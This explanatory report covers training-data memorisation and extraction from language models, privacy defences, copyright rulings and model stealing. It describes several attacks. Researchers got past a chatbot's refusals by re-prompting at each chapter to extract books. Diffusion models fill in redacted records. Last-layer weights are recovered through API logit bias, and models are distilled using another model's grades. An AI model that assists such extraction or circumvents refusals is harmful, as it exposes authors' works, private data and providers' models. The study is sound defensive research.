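| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text, but they extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright in the United States. When they tried *A Game of Thrones* with GPT-4.1, none of the output counted as extracted text. The model wrote its own version with the same characters and similar events.

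The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model and usually report the best single run. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is particularly hard to interpret because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each later chapter and repeated the requests it had refused, so a refusal is weak evidence of what the weights contain.

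As a check, the team tried the same method on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue even its opening, so it is very unlikely that they were reconstructing *Harry Potter* from general knowledge of similar books.

The researchers reported their findings to the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after that, although Anthropic had by then removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product. All four models are now well behind the newest ones, so the percentages describe the products of 2025. The results still show that refusals and filters don't always stop a paying customer from extracting whole books.

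The researchers acknowledge that this is a slow and expensive way to pirate books. The low cost on Gemini and Grok matters more for other kinds of text. Someone might pay a few dollars for a passage that is not for sale anywhere, if the model had memorised it and they knew how it began.

### Why extraction tests need comparison passages

In July 2026 many of the same researchers proposed a correction to how the field measures memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that producing a passage from the training data doesn't prove that a model memorised it. The model might have copied the passage from the query, or predicted it because the wording was ordinary.

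A chatbot asked to repeat a line from a television series will do so whether or not the line was in its training data. Few researchers would call this extraction, but more elaborate methods can also mistake text supplied through the prompt for memorised text. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced a method that searches for a short, specially constructed query that makes a model output a given sentence, and they treated success as a sign of memorisation. The method worked on a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues then got the same model to output a remark that a basketball player had made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

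Their remedy is to run every test twice, once on training passages and once on similar passages that the model can't have seen. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, they took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of training and 5,000 from entries dated afterwards. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it exactly reproduced the text that followed.

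| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model's general ability to predict text accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction for ten-token continuations (1.84 ÷ 7.54 ≈ 24%) and almost none for 50-token ones. The 0.04% at 50 tokens came from a single match, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

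The comparison passages can also set the threshold for calling something memorised. Suppose a researcher has N comparison passages and calculates the model's probability for each. For a suspected training passage s, the researcher then works out

(1 + number of comparison passages at least as probable as s) / (N + 1)

If the result is 0.001, only about one passage in 1,000 would score this high without memorisation. At that threshold, after subtracting the expected false positives, Cooper and colleagues found memorisation in 2.64% of the 50-token continuations and 1.06% of the ten-token ones. Short tests produce bigger raw numbers, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation. The test will also overestimate memorisation if the unseen passages are harder to predict for some unrelated reason, such as covering newer subjects.

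### Which earlier findings this weakens

The correction most weakens studies that relied on short matches. Cooper examined one such study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in detail after people planning copyright lawsuits asked whether they could cite it. The paper reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some further training.

The paper's method was to give the model a detailed summary of each section of a book, ask for a full version in the author's style, repeat this 100 times, and then count every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance, and a summary that supplies the names and events makes chance matches more likely. In 24 of its 243 tests, the paper reported that a model had memorised 20% to 51% of a book, even though no answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of the section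 it was meant to reproduce.

The authors did not test the method on books published after training, but they did test a version in which the extra training used invented stories, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described such results as almost no extraction, although elsewhere the same score would mean that the model had memorised a fifth of the book. Cooper accepts that the paper also found real extraction, including one passage of about 460 words. Cooper's review isn't neutral, because Cooper co-wrote several of the competing studies, but anyone could settle the matter by testing the method on books published after training.

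Findings based on long passages are much more reliable. OpenAI helped confirm what was in GPT-2's training data. The ChatGPT study counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, and Ahmed's team required 100 words and also tested a novel the model had not seen. The 2025 study of books probably underestimated memorisation, because its threshold of one success in 1,000 tries was far stricter than necessary, judging by the results for the comparison passages.

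Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same writers, which the model had not seen. After they removed quotations from older works, the most probable 50-token passage in an unseen book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for Llama 3.1 70B. Any higher probability was evidence of memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

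Most of this text would never come out. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 tries per passage, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for text that the comparison shows the model stored and that a realistic number of queries would bring out.

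The correction also addresses the opposite mistake, made in some 2025 papers, of arguing that extraction proves little because models can complete real text they were never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that those papers may have missed near-copies of the text in the training data, and that a comparison would show how much a model can do by prediction alone. Models seem able to do very little this way when passages are 50 tokens or longer.

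### How often training text appears in ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers were trying to extract training data, but the developers' claim is about people who only want a letter or a summary. Aerni's team tested that claim with 3,696 harmless requests to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and with about 73,000 real conversations. Because the companies don't publish their training data, the team searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the chatbots' responses.

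On average, about 7% to 15% of each model's output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word online. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so a match can be a stock phrase. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers to the researchers' requests contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

Aerni and colleagues made two comparisons of their own, which make their findings less vulnerable to the July correction. People who wrote stories and explanations for the same requests produced fewer matches than the models, and half of the human texts had none. Human film reviews were an exception on average, because some reviewers had plagiarised. The models also produced almost twice as much matching text about news events from before the end of their training as about later ones. Memorisation therefore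 contributes to the overlap, but roughly half of the overlap would probably occur without it.

Requests for explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as requests for creative writing. The longest match in the study came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Much of such a tutorial is standard commands, which a user would want the model to get exactly right.

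Researchers can check open models more directly because they can search the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) did this for three models in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, testing one of them on two sets of data. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
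|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The last row is surprising because a model with no prompt often reproduced as much training data as one under attack. Barmina and colleagues found that most of the reproduced text appears many times in the training data, such as software licences, code and standard notices. But for one model, 6.6% of the unprompted outputs contained a long passage that appeared only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% when the model received the start of a document.

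The study also suggests that the standard test overlooks some leaks. When a model received the start of a document, it produced the true continuation only 1.0–2.2% of the time. A researcher who checked only for that continuation would have missed most of the long matches, which came from other documents.

These were base models, which only continue text and have not been trained as chatbots, and few people send a chatbot an empty message. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a commercial assistant. Together with Aerni's results, they support the developers' claim that a user who makes an ordinary request will seldom receive a long copied passage. But even a low rate per answer can add up across a large service. If a service gave 100 million answers a day and 0.01% of them contained a 1,000-character match, that would be 10,000 a day, and users would have no way of knowing which ones.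 The other question in the lawsuits is whether models store long passages at all. Large models regularly do, and the amount varies enormously from one text to another.

### Personal data and secrets

Famous books are the easiest text to extract because they appear many times in the training data, their openings are well known, and a researcher can check the result against a printed copy. A private phone number is harder to extract because it may appear only once, and the attacker may not know what text came before it. The attacker also can't tell from the output whether the number is correct.

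The last problem limits the formula for repeated tries. If a model gives someone's real number 1% of the time and a made-up one the other 99%, then 69 tries give an even chance that the real number is somewhere in the list, but the attacker still has to work out which one it is. Carlini's team faced this problem with GPT-2, where only about a third of the passages it flagged as possibly memorised were word-for-word training text. A number that the model repeats far more often than any other would be easier to spot, and an attacker who can test the results, for example by trying a password, doesn't need to rely on repetition.

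The 50-token rule doesn't suit secrets either. It exists because short pieces of ordinary prose are predictable, but a randomly generated key is not, so even a short exact match would be strong evidence of memorisation. A fair comparison would use other random strings in the same format that were never in the training data. Email addresses fall between prose and random keys, because many employers build them from a person's name and a model could guess one without having stored it.

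The best recent figures for personal data come from models that researchers trained further on real email. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, used 10,000 messages from Enron, an American company whose internal email became public after its collapse. They gave Llama 2 7B the text before an email address in one of these messages and let it continue. The model recovered 35.9% of the addresses.

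They also tested diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with blanks and fills them in any order. Given only the preceding text, these models leak less personal data than ordinary ones, as Luo's team had also found. But they can use the text on both sides of a gap. An attacker with a copy of the messages in which the personal details were blacked out could ask a diffusion model to fill the gaps, and one model recovered 40.5% of the addresses this way. An attacker could plausibly have such a copy, because courts and regulators regularly release redacted documents.

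These percentages are much higher than an attacker could expect from a general-purpose chatbot, because Wang and Asokan trained the models on the same small set of messages five times to produce enough memorisation to measure. Some of the addresses may also have been guessable, but no comparison with unseen messages is available for the ordinary model to show how many. The experiment is closer to a company training a rented model further on its own mail or support tickets. If the company then uses that model in a public chatbot, customers could extract details about employees or other customers, and the provider's tests of the original model would not have revealed the risk.

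For large shared models, there is much less evidence about the extraction of personal data than about the extraction of books. GPT-2 output a real person's contact details, so such leaks can happen. But outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they can't count the private details in it or calculate what share could be extracted. Providers could do both, and they could test for leakage by planting invented names and numbers in the training data at known frequencies, keeping similar ones out for comparison, and reporting how many of each the finished model produces within a fixed number of queries.

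## Whether leakage can be prevented in training or only at the output

When a person pastes a contract into a chatbot, the provider may use it to train the model that later answers a stranger in a shopping app. The stranger could see the contract's wording only if the provider trained on the chat, the model memorised the passage and a query made the model reproduce it. To prevent this, a provider can leave the chat out of the training data, train in a way that limits memorisation, or filter the model's answers.

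### What providers may train on

OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for personal plans, and opting out applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. If a user who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

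According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google trains on personal users' Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. Turning the setting off stops this unless the user sends feedback, but it also disconnects Gmail and the other Workspace apps. Personal users who want Gemini to search their mail therefore have to let Google train on their saved chats. Google treats chats imported from other companies' AI products the same way, so it could train Gemini on a conversation that OpenAI had agreed not to use.

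Microsoft trains on conversations with its consumer Copilot unless the user opts out. It excludes email and uploaded files, and says it removes names, phone numbers and addresses before training. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic trains on personal users' chats if they allow it. It then keeps the data for five years. Business customers get stricter terms. Google, for instance, promises Workspace customers it will not use their content to train models outside their organisation without permission.

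| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default, including on API requests |
| Google | Trains on saved chats while Keep Activity is on | No training outside the organisation without permission |
| Microsoft | Trains on Copilot chats unless the user opts out | No training on chats from work accounts |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user allows it | Separate terms for Claude for Work and the API |

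These terms are less clear about a personal user's connected files. Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. If a user asks for their licence plate number, Gemini finds it in a photo, and Google trains on the question and answer after filtering out or obscuring personal data. But if users connect their apps to Google's search services instead, Google reserves the right to train generative models on data from those apps. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected files from training, but not text that a user copies into the chat.

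The filter matters a great deal here because an assistant's answers often repeat private details from the files it has just read. If a provider trained on 100 million chats, 1% of them contained a private phone number, and the filter missed 2% of those, the training data would still include 20,000 chats with private phone numbers.

### Shared weights and separate files

When an assistant takes a fact about someone from a file or a stored memory, ordinary software controls what enters the context and can check permissions first. Google's Workspace assistant, for example, retrieves only documents the user already has permission to open, and does not show a user's session to anyone else.

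A provider can't set permissions on a model's weights so that only the person whose chat influenced them can read them. Deleting a chat also leaves the model unchanged if the provider has already trained on it, whereas Gemini stops drawing on a deleted email, though this may take a few days.

The safest way to handle private facts is to keep them in files and train the model only on the general skill of finding them. Woodward describes Google's aim similarly. A planted instruction could still make the assistant send the files elsewhere.

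### Leaving text out and removing duplicates

Leaving text out of the training data is the only method here that is certain to prevent leakage, but it works only for the copy left out. Other copies may still be used for training. A company may keep a document in a business account that its provider never trains on, but an employee may paste the same document into a personal account, or a client may have put it on a public website.

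Providers can also remove repeated text from the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

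Removing duplicates also improves the model, so a provider has little reason not to do it. But the software looks for long matching passages, so it can miss a phone number that appears in hundreds of otherwise different emails. Models also memorise some text that appears only once, so even a perfect search for duplicates would leave some risk.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

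P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If both were zero, the record would have no effect on the model.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that it had trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If a sequence contains a random ten-digit number, a model that had never seen the number would have a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1.2 billion.

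To achieve this, the training software controls how each sequence changes the weights. In ordinary training, it takes a batch of sequences, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. The private version is

average change = (1/B) × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise)

Here B is the number of sequences in the batch and gᵢ is the change from sequence i. The clip function shrinks any change larger than a fixed limit, so no single sequence can affect the model too much. The software then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. When thousands of sequences share a pattern, such as a rule of grammar, their changes add up to far more than the noise. The change from a single phone number is about as large as the noise, so the noise mostly hides it.

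Large batches help because the software divides the noise by the batch size. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma*, private training also tends to be less stable and needs much more computation.

The model's quality is also lower. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

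| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used those of Gemma 2. But the especially large loss on trivia makes sense, because clipping and noise make any detail that appears in only a few documents harder to learn, whether or not it is private. A provider could restore some of the facts by letting the model search for them, but nobody has yet shown that a model near the size of today's leading ones can be trained privately at an acceptable cost.

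### Why VaultGemma still reproduced some text

Google's team ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples of VaultGemma's training data. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, although they found some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi's *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* reports a different result for text that was more likely to be memorised. The test used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

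The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers one copy of a sequence. With r copies, the limit grows from e^ε to at least e^(rε). For VaultGemma, this is about 22,000 with five copies and more than ten billion with twelve, at which point the formula no longer rules out a model that always gives the ten-digit number when asked. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, in addition to any copies already on different websites.

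Diwan and colleagues did not run the comparison with unseen passages that Cooper and colleagues recommend, so some of the 7.6% may be good prediction. But prediction can't explain every match. In one, VaultGemma completed the second half of a 40-character code computed from a file's contents, and that half has about 10²⁴ possible values.

They also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In two of 200 answers, they could match some of the details to a real person. This is weak evidence of memorisation, as they acknowledge, because they could not check the training data and an employer's email address is often easy to guess.

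Differential privacy and the removal of duplicates work best together. A provider that trained on chats would also need to apply the privacy guarantee to all of a user's data rather than to each sequence, because people mention their own address, employer and illnesses in many conversations, and a per-sequence guarantee weakens with each repetition.

### Fine-tuning on a customer's data

Companies often fine-tune a rented model, which means training it further on a small set of their own documents. This recreates the conditions that cause memorisation. The model usually processes the whole set several times, so even a document with no duplicates is repeated, and each document makes up a much larger share of the data than it would in the provider's original training.

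Wang and Asokan recovered the email addresses from models fine-tuned in this way. They also found that training such a model again on other data did not remove what it had memorised. With diffusion models, which can fill in text in any order, they could sometimes recover a user's question from a known answer. A company that fine-tunes a diffusion model on support chats could therefore expose what its customers had asked, even if its published answers contain nothing private.

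Differential privacy suits fine-tuning in that the private data enter only at this stage. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes free tools for it. Differentially private fine-tuning doesn't protect anything the model memorised earlier, and it works less well on small datasets. If a company used batches of 1,000 sequences with the same clipping and noise as VaultGemma, the noise in each averaged gradient would be about 500 times larger.

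An easier precaution is to limit who can use the fine-tuned model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the provider's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the provider loads a customer's additional weights only for that customer's requests, an email memorised in them can't reach other customers, though it can still reach the customer's own users.

### Unlearning after training

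The sure way to remove text from a trained model is to train a new one without it, but for a large model this takes months and a great deal of money. Unlearning methods try to get a similar result cheaply, typically by training the existing model further so that it gives the unwanted text a low probability, while also training it on other material to preserve its general ability.

Unlearning may only make the text harder to reach. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this rounding to models after unlearning. For unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge was accessible before rounding and 83% after. The unlearning had probably changed the weights so little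 that rounding undid most of the change.

This is a particular problem for a provider with many platforms, which might run the full model in its own chatbot and a rounded version in a phone app. The provider could test the chatbot and find a person's details gone while the phone app still gave them out. Further training can also bring text back, as when Rando and Tramèr recovered newspaper articles from ChatGPT. A provider that offers fine-tuning would have to test for unlearned text before and after fine-tuning.

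### Filters on the output

A provider can check each answer before the user sees it, without changing the model's weights. The simplest filter keeps an index of the training data and blocks any answer that shares a long enough run of words with it. Microsoft says it filters out previously published material. An index-based filter can be very reliable against exact copies, and the provider can add a new document to the index in minutes.

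In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. Memorised text still got through with small changes in style or wording. Sometimes the model produced a slightly altered version without being prompted to, because when the filter blocked the exact next word, the model generated a different one and continued.

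Cooper and colleagues found that, for some passages, the model had no chance of producing the exact 50 tokens under the usual settings, but more than an 85% chance of producing a version with at most five tokens changed. A filter that looks for all 50 tokens would never block these near-copies.

A filter that blocked shorter matches would catch these altered passages, but it would also block many harmless answers. If a model substitutes five tokens in a passage of 50, the other 45 fall into at most six unbroken runs, and at least one run must contain eight tokens or more. A filter that blocked any match of eight tokens would therefore catch every such passage. But eight tokens are only about six words, and Aerni and colleagues found that chatbots' ordinary answers often contain slightly longer strings that also appear online.

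Word matching fails on translated text, since a French version of an English letter may share only names and numbers with the original. Another language model could compare meanings instead, but it would have to distinguish a translated private letter from a legitimate summary of a public one. Filters for phone numbers have a similar problem, because a shop's number looks like a private person's.

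An output filter protects only the products that use it. A provider can put one in front of its API and cover every outside app, but if anyone can download the model's weights, it cannot enforce a filter on the copies they run. Even where a filter is in place, blocking exact matches can leak information, because a blocked answer suggests to an attacker that the text was in the training data.

### The dispute over whether a model contains copies

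Lawyers disagree about whether a provider meets its legal obligations by successfully filtering memorised text out of its answers. If that text counts as a copy inside the model, the provider may be breaking the law even if no user ever sees the text.

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple questions about a song's words had been enough to make ChatGPT reproduce them. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the judges ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. They also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify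 the particular data in the model that made up each song.

EU law lets companies copy works to analyse text and data, but the Munich court thought this exception clearly did not apply, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher court. In July 2026 the Regional Court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company. *KI-Urteil* (2026) notes that this judgment isn't final either.

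The High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week before the Munich judgment. Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the model's weights did not store or reproduce them. The cases differ in their facts as well as their law, since OpenAI's model reproduced the lyrics on request.

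Google's position is close to the London court's. The VaultGemma Team says in a footnote that a model does not contain a copy of its training data, but memorises attributes of the data from which it can sometimes generate the text. This is a defensible description of the weights, because nobody can open the file and find a sentence in it, but the same is true of a song in a compressed audio file without the right software. When a model can produce nearly all of a novel from its first few words, the extraction evidence supports the Munich court on the facts, although it cannot settle what "copy" means in a statute.

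The EU's Court of Justice may take some time to rule on training. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought the court's first case on generative AI against Google. In November 2026, the court's adviser Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the case's two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless concludes that training involves acts of reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow his advice, they will leave the training questions open.

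Szpunar also thinks a chatbot that fetches news articles live can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Keeping text in retrieved files instead of the model's weights therefore helps with privacy but doesn't remove the copyright problem.

### Personal data in the weights

Privacy regulators have also considered whether a language model stores the personal data it was trained on. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, so merely storing a model does not fall under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case.

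Under the Board's test, a model is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting the personal data used in training and the risk of a user obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use. A provider would therefore need to show how it chose and filtered its training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction attacks. Output filters help show that the risk from queries is low, but they offer less protection if the model's weights might leak or the provider gives the model away.

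### What each position would require of a provider

If only outputs count as copies, a provider can keep one set of weights and put a good filter in front of every platform. It would have to prevent outside developers from switching the filter off, and it could respond to a complaint about a work by adding that work to the filter's index. Its remaining liability would depend on how often near-copies and translations got through.

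If the Munich court is right, the filter can stop infringement in the answers but not in the weights. The provider would have to license the lyrics, leave them out of the next model, or remove them from the current one by a method a court would accept. Because all the platforms share the weights, one successful claim could affect every product, including those that have nothing to do with music. A separate model for Germany would limit the damage, but the provider would lose some of the savings that make sharing worthwhile.

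Differential privacy would help much more with personal data than with copyright, because it hides text that appears only once or a few times. Most private details are that rare, but song lyrics and popular novels appear in thousands of places, so a provider has to find and remove the copies or pay for a licence. The Board's test for personal data depends on how likely extraction is, so a provider could pass it without proving that the weights contain no personal data.

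The legal position also affects where a provider can operate. Companies often train their models in the United States, outside the reach of European copyright law. But if the weights contain copies of protected works, a provider makes new copies whenever it loads the model onto a server in Germany, wherever the training took place.

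## How much of a model can be copied through its interface

People use the term "model theft" for three ways of copying a model. One is to break into the provider's servers and take the weights, which is a matter of ordinary computer security. The other two need only a customer's account, which normally gives access to the model's answers but not its weights. An outsider can use those answers to calculate a few of the weights or to train a second model to give similar answers.

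One way to copy a model is to calculate its weights exactly, so that the copied part behaves like the original on every input. Another is to imitate it with a model that does about as well on the tasks the copier cares about, even if its answers differ. Copiers have so far calculated only a small part of the weights of large language models, but they can reproduce much of what a model does by imitation, without learning any of its weights.

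### Calculating the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover exact weights from a deployed large language model. Before such a model picks a token, its earlier layers condense the whole context into a list of h numbers. The last layer turns this list into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a further step converts the scores into probabilities. If p is the prompt and g(p) is the internal list, then

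scores = W × g(p)

W is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 8,192.

A toy model with five words and two internal numbers, a and b, shows why this matters. The second column below gives the model's last layer as sums.

| Word | How the model scores it | Prompt 1 (a = 1, b = 2) | Prompt 2 (a = 3, b = 1) | Prompt 3 (a = 5, b = 0) |
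|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | a | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| rain | b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | a + b | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| blue | 2a + b | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| run | a − b | −1 | 2 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the five scores for each prompt. In every row, the score for prompt 3 is twice the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. Any later prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, so the attacker can conclude that the model has two internal numbers. For a real model, the attacker sends more than h prompts and counts how many score lists are not mixtures of earlier ones. Rounding blurs the count slightly, but singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, usually shows a sharp drop after the h-th value.

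The same scores reveal the last layer, W, with one ambiguity. If Q is the table whose two columns are the scores for prompts 1 and 2, then Q = W × H, where H contains the two internal lists. The attacker doesn't know H, and so has W only up to an unknown linear change. No number of queries can remove this ambiguity completely, because for any invertible 2 × 2 table G, a model with last layer W × G and internal lists G⁻¹ × g(p) gives exactly the same scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow the ambiguity by using the fact that many models rescale their internal lists to lie on a sphere, which leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection.

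Carlini and colleagues knew of no provider that returned full lists of scores. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could raise the scores of a few tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five, and repeat this to reconstruct the whole list. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

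| OpenAI model | Internal size (h) | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, in order to keep the weights secure.

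The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the LLaMA model above, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million (0.4%) of the model's 65 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer beneath, because the steps between layers are not linear and the argument about mixtures does not apply there. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* looks one layer deeper and finds that the scores can sometimes be used to measure how narrow that layer is, but this does not recover its weights.

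OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but developers use it to keep a model's output within a required format. Forbidding customers to combine logit bias with token probabilities makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it. A provider can also add noise to the scores, which makes them somewhat less useful, or pad the last layer with false dimensions so that the model looks wider than it is. Hiding probabilities also hinders outside researchers, because the more sensitive tests for memorised training data depend on those probabilities.

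### Training an imitation

Distillation needs no scores. The copier sends many requests to the original model, known as the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. If x is a request and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P_student(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss falls as the student model becomes more likely to produce the teacher model's text. The two models can have completely different designs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

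The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, having Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A student can then learn from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, using Claude's grades as the reward.

The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is especially valuable, because a correct final answer shows the student little about how to reach it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites earlier work in which students trained on such reasoning matched their teachers, and occasionally beat them, at a fraction of the cost. It also cites studies in which students lost their teachers' safety training. This is unsurprising, since a collection of good answers about code and mathematics contains few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request. The student's developer can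 choose to add its own safeguards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own distillation experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use. The student models also became more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, even when the teacher model's answers contained little about either. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

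An imitator still needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it. The copy learns mainly what the imitator's requests draw out, so skills nobody asked about may not transfer. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at much lower cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The same memo also said that the copiers fail to replicate the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). These statements can both be true if distilled models do well on published tests and worse elsewhere.

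### The campaigns alleged in 2026

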